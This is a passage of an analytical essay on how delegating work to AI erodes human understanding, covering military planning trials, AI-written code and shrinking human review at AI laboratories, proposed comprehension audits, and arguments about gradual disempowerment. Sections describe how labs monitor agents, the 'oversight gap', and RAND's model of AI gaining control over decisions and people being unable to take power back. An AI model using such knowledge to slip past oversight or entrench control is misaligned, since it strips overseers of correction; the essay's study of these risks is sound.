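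A plan might list both protecting bases and moving supplies to an ally as essential. If there are only enough aircraft for one, the officers carrying out the plan won't learn from it which to choose. Denzel grants that staffs wrote evasive plans before AI. But a coherent plan used to take a lot of work, which forced planners to dwell on the difficult parts. He has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision.

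The Royal Australian Air Force presents the same argument in a short teaching summary on its Runway site, and also warns that coherence is not the same as a decision. The summary follows Denzel so closely that it is probably not an independent observation.

Army doctrine already provides a partial remedy by expecting commanders to name a main effort, the unit whose task matters most at a given time, and give it the largest share of support. But an AI model given the doctrine will name one too, so a main effort named in the plan doesn't show that the commander has thought through the choice. The commander needs to be able to explain why that unit comes first and which other unit will go without support.

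Denzel also found that AI could expose the problem. His team had models describe the command's purpose in several ways, which would once have taken too long. Each version was coherent, but each failed in a different place, usually by favouring one of the command's roles at the expense of another. The planners concluded that no single description would work and advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities. They seem to have understood their headquarters better as a result. The example is slightly awkward for Denzel's view that campaigns succeed when somebody ranks the priorities, because the team declined to rank the three roles.

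Some test results support his worry. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, using ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the models' briefs. The best model got 62% right. Across the main group of models, the briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that required a judgement not found in any document. The models scored especially low, at 31%, on identifying what the commander would still need to know before upcoming decisions.

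In one scenario, American forces must protect Cuban civilians immediately while preparing plans for regime change that they are not yet allowed to carry out. One scoring item is whether the brief brings out the tension between these two tasks, the sort of choice that Denzel says a tidy plan can hide. About 60% of the points lost were for omissions. An omission leaves no wrong sentence to correct, so a staff officer checking the brief would have to know the situation well enough to notice what was missing.

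Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have human staffs write briefs for comparison. The four experienced planners who graded a sample only moderately agreed with each other, so a human staff might well have missed many of the same points.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The most direct comparison of staff work with and without AI comes from the Army's Command and General Staff College. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley, reports that 14 students analysed a mission in the usual way in about five hours, a total of about 70 person-hours. Two other students did it with AI agents in two hours, including an hour to set the agents up, a total of four person-hours.

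Weist and Kepley rated the AI-assisted brief as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% excluding slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. Their scale defines 100% as an exact match with the human brief, so an AI brief could lose marks even where it was better. They preferred some of the AI's text, including its mission statement, but they blame gaps in the agents' instructions for missing elements such as risk assessments.

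Nobody tested what the students knew afterwards. One group of fourteen had spent five hours on the problem, and the other group, a pair, had spent two hours, half of that setting up software. The pair could have used the three hours they saved to explain their analysis to the other members of a full staff and let them challenge it. A fair test of understanding would compare the two staffs after that discussion. Weist and Kepley acknowledge the criticism that a polished AI analysis can hide trade-offs that a human staff would have argued about. They reply that careful human checking deals with this, but they did not test whether it does.

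Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports on an Air Force experiment in autumn 2025 in which military personnel and AI tools from six companies tackled the same problems, such as rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable. The tools were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable.

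Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, gave several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately put participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, and the company with the best tool had reformatted all the data beforehand. The 97% figure is for the best of six tools, while the 48% covers everyone's options. The experiment compared machines with people, so it doesn't show how well a staff using the tools would have done or how well it would have understood the result.

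Two smaller exercises suggest when AI helps a staff understand its plan. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Weist, Kepley and Braxton Musgrove, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a staff playing out a plan in which three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The AI predicted that the smaller force would keep 75% of its combat power. The officers thought this too optimistic and asked for its reasoning. The prediction assumed the full air and artillery support in the plan, while the officers had unconsciously assumed that this support would achieve little. When they told the AI to assume weak support, its prediction fell to 55%.

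This shows only that the AI's prediction moved in a sensible direction, though the three officers take it as proof that the AI's logic was sound. The same AI had often favoured friendly forces when they gave it more detailed instructions. Still, the staff discovered one of its own hidden assumptions because the officers distrusted the AI's answer enough to question it.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that in July 2025, a team playing a game at the Army War College asked an AI system based on GPT-4o for a plan and adopted it, although the plan ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw half an hour into the game, but one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and a current model might not make that mistake. They advise officers to think about a problem before consulting AI, and to stop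 using it whenever they feel they are losing their understanding of the plan.

That advice depends on officers noticing when their understanding is slipping, which the programmers in Oertel and colleagues' study often could not do. This may be hardest for officers working outside their own field. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) studied students at the Marine Corps' staff college who had a language model available in four planning exercises. Students used it most in the early analysis and on subjects they did not know well. One artillery officer was much keener to consult it when planning supplies or information operations, where he had the most to learn from it but was least able to notice a mistake.

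Chapa and Cantu also found that students often turned to one another instead of the tool. They see this as an obstacle to adoption and recommend fixed points at which a team has to consider the AI's output. Students' habit of consulting each other is good news for anyone worried about lost deliberation, at least while the planners share a room and have time to talk, but a two-person team doing the work of fourteen has fewer colleagues to ask.

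*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports a German experiment on intelligence analysis, which feeds into planning, that came closer to testing what people had learned. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to work with or without AI search and summaries. Participants had half an hour to answer a commander's questions about a poison gas attack in Syria, using 50 news articles. The AI users gave better answers, and their probability estimates were closer to experts'. They had to write the answers in their own words and cite sources, so AI evidently helped them find out what had happened. But they could consult the articles throughout, so the experiment does not show what they would have known without access to the articles and AI.

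The captains at Fort Polk expect that to happen in a real war, and advise staffs to practise planning without their tools. A training centre could use the same situation as a test. Some brigades would plan with AI and others without, and halfway through the mock battle the umpires would cut the battalions off from headquarters. They would ask each battalion commander separately what the brigade was trying to achieve and which unit mattered most, then watch whether the battalions' next moves fitted together. The umpires would question the battalion commanders because they get more time to prepare when the brigade issues its order faster, but may learn less about the arguments behind it.

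## AI companies and their staff's grasp of AI-written code and research

When a system breaks in a way nobody foresaw, programmers have to rely on their own understanding of it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this understanding, which he called a theory of the program, is the main thing programmers produce, ahead of the program's text. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, justify why each part is as it is, and see how to change it when users want something new. Naur thought that documentation could never fully convey this theory.

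One of Naur's two examples was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly different language. The second group had the code, thorough documentation and the first group's advice, but still proposed additions that would have spoiled the design. The first group immediately saw simpler solutions that used what the design already offered. Later programmers worked on the compiler without the first group's guidance, and their additions made its original structure useless. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs.

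Two cases are weak evidence, and Naur's second group had no machine that could read the whole program and answer questions about it. A language model can now explain what code does, often very well. Its explanation is less likely to include why the original programmers rejected another design, because they may never have written that down.

Software teams spread such knowledge through code review, in which a colleague checks a programmer's proposed change, or "pull request", before it joins the shared code. In a study at Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird (2013), developers and managers said that they reviewed code mainly to find faults. The reviews found fewer faults than they expected, but also spread knowledge of the code and made team members aware of each other's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites the same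 study for the finding that reviewers' main difficulty is understanding the change. A company that gives reviewing to AI may therefore catch as many faults as before while its staff learn less.

### What staff at the laboratories still read

AI now writes most of the new code at the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI and Google also report 75% or more, according to Bodkin and colleagues. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this overstates the productivity gain, but it is a fair measure of how much code there is to read. An engineer who needed an hour a day to read their merged code in 2024 would now need eight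 hours.

In September 2026 Anthropic published broader figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" about 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the work. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone.

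A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. The exact level therefore depends on a model's judgement of its own role. The report also describes how Anthropic monitors its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Software flags about 100,000 transcripts of their work each week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. This may catch the most dangerous behaviour, but reviewers learn almost nothing from it about the agents' ordinary work.

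Some staff say they have mostly stopped reading the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". A colleague who posts under the name roon wrote that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier, but now had to ask one model to read another's output. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are remarks by a few people, some of whom were writing to warn about AI. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and reported "both hope and concern", but most of this change came later.

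Another Anthropic employee said that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and that each favour created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Now they ask Claude because it is faster. As with the analyst who no longer calls the warehouse, people stop learning which of their colleagues know what, a loss that no measure of code would show.

Google DeepMind's account in October 2026 was calmer than Anthropic's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the laboratory saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The two companies differ less than this suggests, because Claude did none of Anthropic's measured work entirely alone. Some of the people involved in that work still say they have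 lost track of the details, so people can steer a change without understanding it. By the following month, DeepMind was more optimistic about its pace. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

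Outsiders have difficulty checking any of this. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. AI mostly assists researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions alone to the most important parts of training. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other developers from using the information to speed up their own work.

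### The oversight gap

More automation does not automatically mean less oversight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. They then define

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

A company can achieve less oversight than it has the capacity for. It may employ people who could understand a change but give them no time to read it, as the Ministry of Defence did with at least some of its Nimrod staff.

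AI can narrow the gap by freeing researchers from routine work, which gives them more time for checking. Agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them constantly, which human employees would not accept. Better models may also make fewer errors. But AI can also widen the gap. Researchers who no longer work directly with the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors, and a company may decide it needs fewer researchers. Agents also produce more experiments and code to check. If progress speeds up, each decision matters more, because the next model may be a bigger jump in ability than the last.

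The companies take the second possibility seriously. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced a statement that there is "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies measure the gap. They suggest, among other things, looking back at defects that surfaced late and recording how much human and automated review each had received. This would be useful, but it produces results only after the defects have surfaced. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar objection to the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, none of which measures what staff understand.

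### A company that doubled its output

The best data on both sides of the gap come from an ordinary software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them. The paper's more cautious estimate is that AI use multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5 and that other changes at the company account for the rest of the increase.

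The code did not get visibly worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers who merged an AI-written change were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the following two weeks. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people had not split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target.

This counts against the prediction that a company will soon suffer if its engineers stop writing code. But He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality. Reversals capture only faults that somebody has noticed, and the study's measures miss outages, security holes and code that later becomes hard to maintain. The researchers also did not ask any developer to explain how a system worked.

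The reviewing changed. Total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table applies the reported shares to that growth, assuming both cover about the same period.

| Pull requests, for every 100 in early 2025 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
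| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, so they were still reading them. There were also more reviewers, so the amount of attention per person stayed roughly the same. But nine times as many changes as before went in without any human review. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the company had more oversight than before but fell further behind the amount it needed, unless the AI reviewers made up the difference.

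Using AI also raised output more in newer code, by about 44% in codebases started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Naur might have predicted this, since much of the theory of an old program is in the heads of people who may have left, and a model has no access to it. But the newer code also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

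### Comments per thousand lines

No laboratory publishes comparable data on its own reviews, so Bodkin and colleagues looked at open-source AI projects, whose code and reviews are public. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026, using data from 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations. By the last quarter, 17% of pull requests showed some trace of AI, and the true share must be higher because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code as in early 2024.

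People still reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for changes with a trace was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared when projects with more contributors counted for more. The number of comments fell far more, from about four per thousand lines reviewed in early 2024 to about 1.8 by June 2026 for changes with no trace of AI and 1.4 for changes with a trace.

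Bodkin and colleagues also looked separately at 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, a rate that suggests heavy automation. The share of their changes that anyone reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% in projects active throughout. Only 3% to 7% received any comment on specific lines.

The researchers call the falling comment rates "suggestive of reduced attention", and the data don't support a much stronger claim. Reviewers may still be writing about as many comments per contributor as before, because there is so much more code. With 2.8 times as much code, 46% of the old comment rate gives 1.3 times as many comments, and 36% gives about the same number. Similarly, at He and colleagues' company, each person's attention held steady while the amount of code grew. AI may also use more lines to do the same job, which would lower comments per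 line even if reviewers understood each change as well as before. And reviewers may have no comments on a change they understand perfectly.

### Comprehension audits

Comments are an indirect sign of understanding, so Bodkin and colleagues propose testing it directly. Other researchers had already suggested a minimum level of human understanding for AI systems, checked with unaided tests. Bodkin and colleagues add a procedure for AI laboratories and a penalty for failing.

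An auditor with the technical knowledge of an expert colleague would work inside the laboratory for months. The auditor picks a "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a change to how a model is trained or a new dataset. A contribution may consist of hundreds of pull requests or agent runs, and the people who directed the work and accepted the results answer for all of it. They learn of the audit only after the auditor has prepared, and the meeting follows soon after, so they have little time to study. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or compose answers.

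The standard requires staff to understand thoroughly how the contribution is designed, how its code behaves and why they made the choices they did. They must also have a good knowledge of the results and how they analysed them. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do so reliably. No one person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team can answer questions about each important point.

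If the team fails, the laboratory has to pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the team shows that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, and the team can appeal.

A fictional case, drafted by Claude and edited by the researchers, illustrates what an audit could find. Five people had built a system that tests many ways of adjusting a model and automatically passes the best version on to other teams. Coding agents had written about 70% of it, and colleagues had reviewed every change. The team leader explained the design well. The auditor asked him what happens to a test run that stops early, and he said the system leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asked to see where the code does this. A colleague found that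 the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knew whether this had ever happened, and the team failed the audit.

In a second case, an engineer had seen a strange result, repeated the test, got a normal result and published that. He did not know what had gone wrong the first time and could not justify ignoring it. He passed the audit because he knew what he had done and which questions were still open. Bodkin and colleagues would have the auditor recommend better practice but not treat bad scientific judgement as a lack of understanding. This makes the audit's findings clearer and gives staff less reason to hide mistakes. It also means a laboratory could pass every audit while doing careless research, as long as its staff understand that research.

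### How many audits are enough

The proposal relies on sampling because nobody could examine every contribution. Auditors can work out how large a sample they need in the same way as officials who read a sample of consultation responses. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, *n* audits give at least a chance *p* of catching one failure or more when

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ ≥ *p*.

Solving for *n* gives

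*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*),

rounded up to a whole number. If a quarter of contributions would fail and the auditors want to be 99% sure of catching one, this is 4.605/0.2877, or just over 16, so they need 17 audits. The other values are:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

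Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore expose a laboratory whose staff had widely lost their grasp of its AI-written work, but if 5% of contributions were failing, the audits would have only a 58% chance of catching any of them. Rare failures can still be dangerous, so Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a sudden rise in output with few comments.

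The formula assumes each audit is an independent draw. Suppose the failures all come from a quarter of the teams, which understand none of their work, and the auditors save time by taking all 17 contributions from two teams. They are in effect making two draws, and their chance of catching a failure is 1 − 0.75², or 44%, instead of 99%. The auditors have to spread the audits across many teams, even though each new team requires more preparation.

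It also assumes that a team without understanding always fails, but such a team could ask a model for a briefing and likely questions, and learn the answers overnight. The short notice and follow-up questions are meant to prevent this. Auditors also look for evidence from when the work was done, such as notes on why the team chose one design over another, although AI can write convincing notes too. If 40% of the teams that should fail pass by rehearsing, the share of contributions that visibly fail drops from 25% to 15%, and the auditors need 29 audits to be 99% sure of catching at least one.

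Rehearsal would still have some value, because people who have crammed well enough to handle an hour and a half of unexpected questions know more about their system than they did when they approved it. Bodkin and colleagues expect that the possibility of an audit will make staff check more carefully, and they cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did so. The memory experiments in which people expected a test also support this. But when a laboratory runs only 17 audits among thousands of contributions, any one team has little reason to expect one.

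Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time over three months, or about 45 hours for each contribution. It would also take 150 hours of staff time, not counting training and the work of giving auditors access. The cost is trivial for a large laboratory, but few people outside the laboratories have the expertise, and those who do may depend on the laboratories for work or access.

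The estimate omits the time staff would have to spend understanding their work well enough to pass, which is probably the largest burden. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to. If they had to master all of it, they would lose much of the speed that AI gives them. Audits would be less burdensome if teams responded by having AI write simpler code and explain it better, and that change might be the most useful effect of the audits. A laboratory in a race with others would be tempted to weaken the standard instead.

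Nobody has yet tried such an audit. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's, but neither has agreed to let them test what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading rules are immature, and that if a trial found no gaps, nobody could tell whether staff understood their work well or the audit had missed gaps.

### Whether anyone needs to follow the code

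Managers have long relied on work they could not follow. The head of an aircraft company cannot check the stress calculations for a wing, and isn't expected to. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, records that some people see AI in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". Chan and colleagues offer an analogy that supports this view. Programmers once wrote in assembly language, which gives instructions to the machine almost one by one. They now write in languages that hide those details, and hardly any of them read the instructions that a compiler produces, but they can build more complex software that still does roughly what they intended.

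But a compiler follows fixed rules to translate a language with precise meanings, and millions of users have tested it. A model has to infer what an ambiguous request means, and may interpret the same request differently tomorrow. The head of the aircraft company also relies on an engineer who understands the wing and can tell her when a new engine would overload it. If AI does the calculations and the engineer only approves them, the head of the company notices no difference, but she may have no one left to ask about the wing. She could ask the model, and its answer may well be right, but she would have to judge it without anyone who knows the wing well enough to spot a mistake.

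This argument weakens as models improve. If they became as dependable as compilers, reading their code would be as pointless as reading assembly language is for most programmers today. But it is hard to know when models have become that dependable, and a laboratory that stops reading their code before it knows loses one of its main ways of finding out.

AI reviewers can already find faults that good engineers miss. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, the company estimated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The test could only favour the AI reviewer, because it looked only at bugs that the old process had missed. A fair comparison would also count the faults that people caught and the AI reviewer would have missed.

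Bacchelli and Bird found that code reviews both catch faults and spread knowledge among colleagues, and even a perfect AI reviewer would take over only the first job. Colleagues learn nothing from an AI's review unless they read it. An Anthropic experiment by Shen and Tamkin suggests that developers who hand a whole task to AI learn little from it either, so a change may enter the code without anyone having understood it. A company could spread knowledge separately. An AI reviewer could check every change for faults and pick out the five each week that most alter how a system works, and the team could spend an hour explaining those to one another. This might spread more knowledge than the old reviews did, since half the pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study got human approval without comment, both before and after AI.

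### Mathematics, where correctness is settled

Mathematicians can now separate the value of understanding a proof from the value of knowing that it is correct, which programmers can seldom do with a program. AI systems prove major theorems, and software called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. Once people have made sure that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant, they have no reason to doubt the result, even if nobody understands the proof. The only remaining question is what people lose by not writing the proof themselves. The Nimrod safety case doesn't isolate that loss, because the safety case was also wrong.

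In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

Support for this view extends beyond a few prizewinners. The International Mathematical Union had already endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a separate text published in June. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026), who co-wrote the declaration, writes that the primary goal of mathematics is "to expand human understanding" and that publicity about AI milestones distorts this goal. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, called the text "a wonderful declaration",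 according to Universiteit Leiden (2026).

The history of mathematics gives the medallists a good argument. Attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem stimulated much of modern number theory long before anyone succeeded, and the ideas they produced have been far more useful than the theorem. If an AI system had supplied a correct proof in 1850, fewer people would have had a reason to develop those ideas, which are comparable to what planners learn while making a plan.

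An AI company could reply that even a correct proof nobody understands gives mathematicians more than they had with only the question. They can study it, ask a model to explain it and perhaps find new ideas in it, as Go players did with the moves of AI programs. People who only want to use a theorem need to know that it is true, not how it was proved. Mathematicians also cite results whose proofs they have never followed, much as managers rely on engineers. Whether AI leaves the field with more or less understanding therefore depends on whether mathematicians still have the time and motive to work through proofs when they can no longer get credit for proving a result first, and nobody has measured this.

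AI laboratories are in a weaker position than mathematicians because they cannot check whether their work is correct in the same way. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets a precise specification, and AI makes this much easier. But nobody knows how to write a specification for a training method that produces a trustworthy model. A laboratory's staff may therefore need to understand their training method to find out whether something is wrong with it, while the mathematicians already know that the proofs they want to understand are right.

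## Whether many small losses weaken human oversight of institutions

A ministry that lets software sort the answers to one consultation probably loses little, and so does a laboratory whose staff approve one AI-written change without following it. But the ministry may also use AI to write its briefings and draft its rules, and the auditors who check the ministry may use AI too. Several writers argue that many such choices, each of them harmless, could leave people unable to oversee the institutions that act in their name. Put together, their argument has five premises:

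1. Each decision to hand work to AI makes sense to the person who takes it.
2. Each one removes some understanding or skill that people used to gain from the work.
3. People who understand less, and whose output looks as good as ever, find it sensible to hand over more.
4. In the end people keep their formal authority but know too little to use it.
5. By then they cannot easily go back.

Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a 33% chance. The first four together have a 41% chance, and if those four are true, the result would be bad even if the fifth is false.

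### Who holds which premise

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put most weight on the pressure to hand work over to AI and the difficulty of taking it back. They think today's economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that economies and states need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, which limits how badly they can neglect people. They argue that AI weakens both this steering and this dependence. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and governments worry about falling behind rival states. Politicians still make the decisions, but they ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Anyone who reviews the result may need more AI to do it.

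Much of this argument does not depend on how well people understand their institutions. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies with present states funded by oil, which can ignore their citizens. The citizens of an oil state may understand their government perfectly and still have no power over it. Protecting deliberation would therefore address only part of the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

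*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) links knowing less to delegating more. It imagines governments in about 2049 that use artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Human judgement looks like an "expensive bottleneck" next to such a system, so a well-run institution cuts it. Officials then get less practice and have less to contribute next time, which makes bypassing them look even more reasonable. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Combining formal ways to contest decisions with rules that reserve attention for the most important problems delays this to 25 to 35 years. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from any government's record, so they are weak evidence of how long the process would take.

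In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, argue that institutions adapt because the people inside them disagree, and that AI takes away "critical points of reflection and conflict". When one employee takes over from another, the newcomer learns the job and also adjusts it to new circumstances. An employer who gives the job to software loses that handover. Hartzog and Silbey also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not passing on a warning of American missiles that turned out to be false. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Their case rests partly on the claim that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas, which is hard to defend now that AI proves major theorems.

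In an essay for Social Europe, Šucha (2026) treats judgement as capital that an institution builds up in its people over decades, and describes how a sensible saving uses it up. A British trial with 20,000 civil servants found that an AI assistant saved each of them about 26 minutes a day. Managers can use the time saved to cut posts. Junior posts go first because AI matches their output most easily, but those are the posts in which people learn judgement. The manager meets a budget target, and nobody is responsible for whether the institution could still work without the system in five years. Šucha argues that the loss does not show in the institution's measurements because they track output, which AI keeps up.

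*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes masking, in which managers see plausible output, conclude that AI has replaced the ability behind it, and so stop hiring the people who would have developed that ability.

### RAND's count of who can decide

None of these arguments measures how far the process has gone. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure it in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever all its members agree, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

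An invented committee that decides by simple majority shows how these measures behave.

| Committee | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | Made up only of people | Made up only of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five officials | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three officials, after two posts go | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three officials and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two officials and three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

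The third AI system matters more than the first two because AI can now outvote the two remaining officials. However, few institutions give AI a vote. Moon and Boudreaux also describe agenda control, in which AI influences which options people see. If AI reduces twelve options to two before five officials vote, the first row of the table still describes their vote, although they never saw the other ten options. To detect this, an evaluator would have to treat the choice of the shortlist as a separate decision.

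The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also fit, so the evaluator has to check who is in the coalition. The mathematics does not prove that people could never leave this state, but in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives practical reasons why they might be unable to. The AI systems in control would have to give power back, people might lack the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly.

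These measures count the people involved but not what they know. The Ministry of Defence would have scored perfectly when it approved the Nimrod safety case, because everyone who approved it was human. Boudreaux suggests additional warning signs, such as how often people override AI and how much time they have to decide. A low override rate is ambiguous, since people also have little reason to override a system that is nearly always right. He and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" based on the model in June 2026. He also told RAND that he felt his own agency had grown with AI, because he could now write software, and that he sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything.

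### How fast skill fades

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why automation can erode the skills of the people who supervise it. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An operator who rarely controls the process loses the skill to do so, yet taking over requires more skill than usual because something has gone wrong. Early automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, but the next generation would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training.

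She also noticed that operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An expert operator who skips this is still skilled but doesn't know the current state of the plant, much like a veteran planner who never worked through this year's plan.

The best-known recent evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

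The study had no comparison group of clinics that never got AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The doctors did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first, so they may have been more tired or rushed. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different task from judging a policy. But if AI did cause the fall, three months was enough to dull a skill these doctors had practised on thousands of patients.

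It is much less clear whether people who have lost ability then delegate more. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect it. In its model, people learn to make better decisions for themselves, and their learning adds to a stock of general knowledge that everyone uses. Good advice from AI gives them less reason to learn, so shared knowledge can decline even if nobody makes a mistake. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, while very accurate AI makes them worse off, and shared knowledge has a tipping point.

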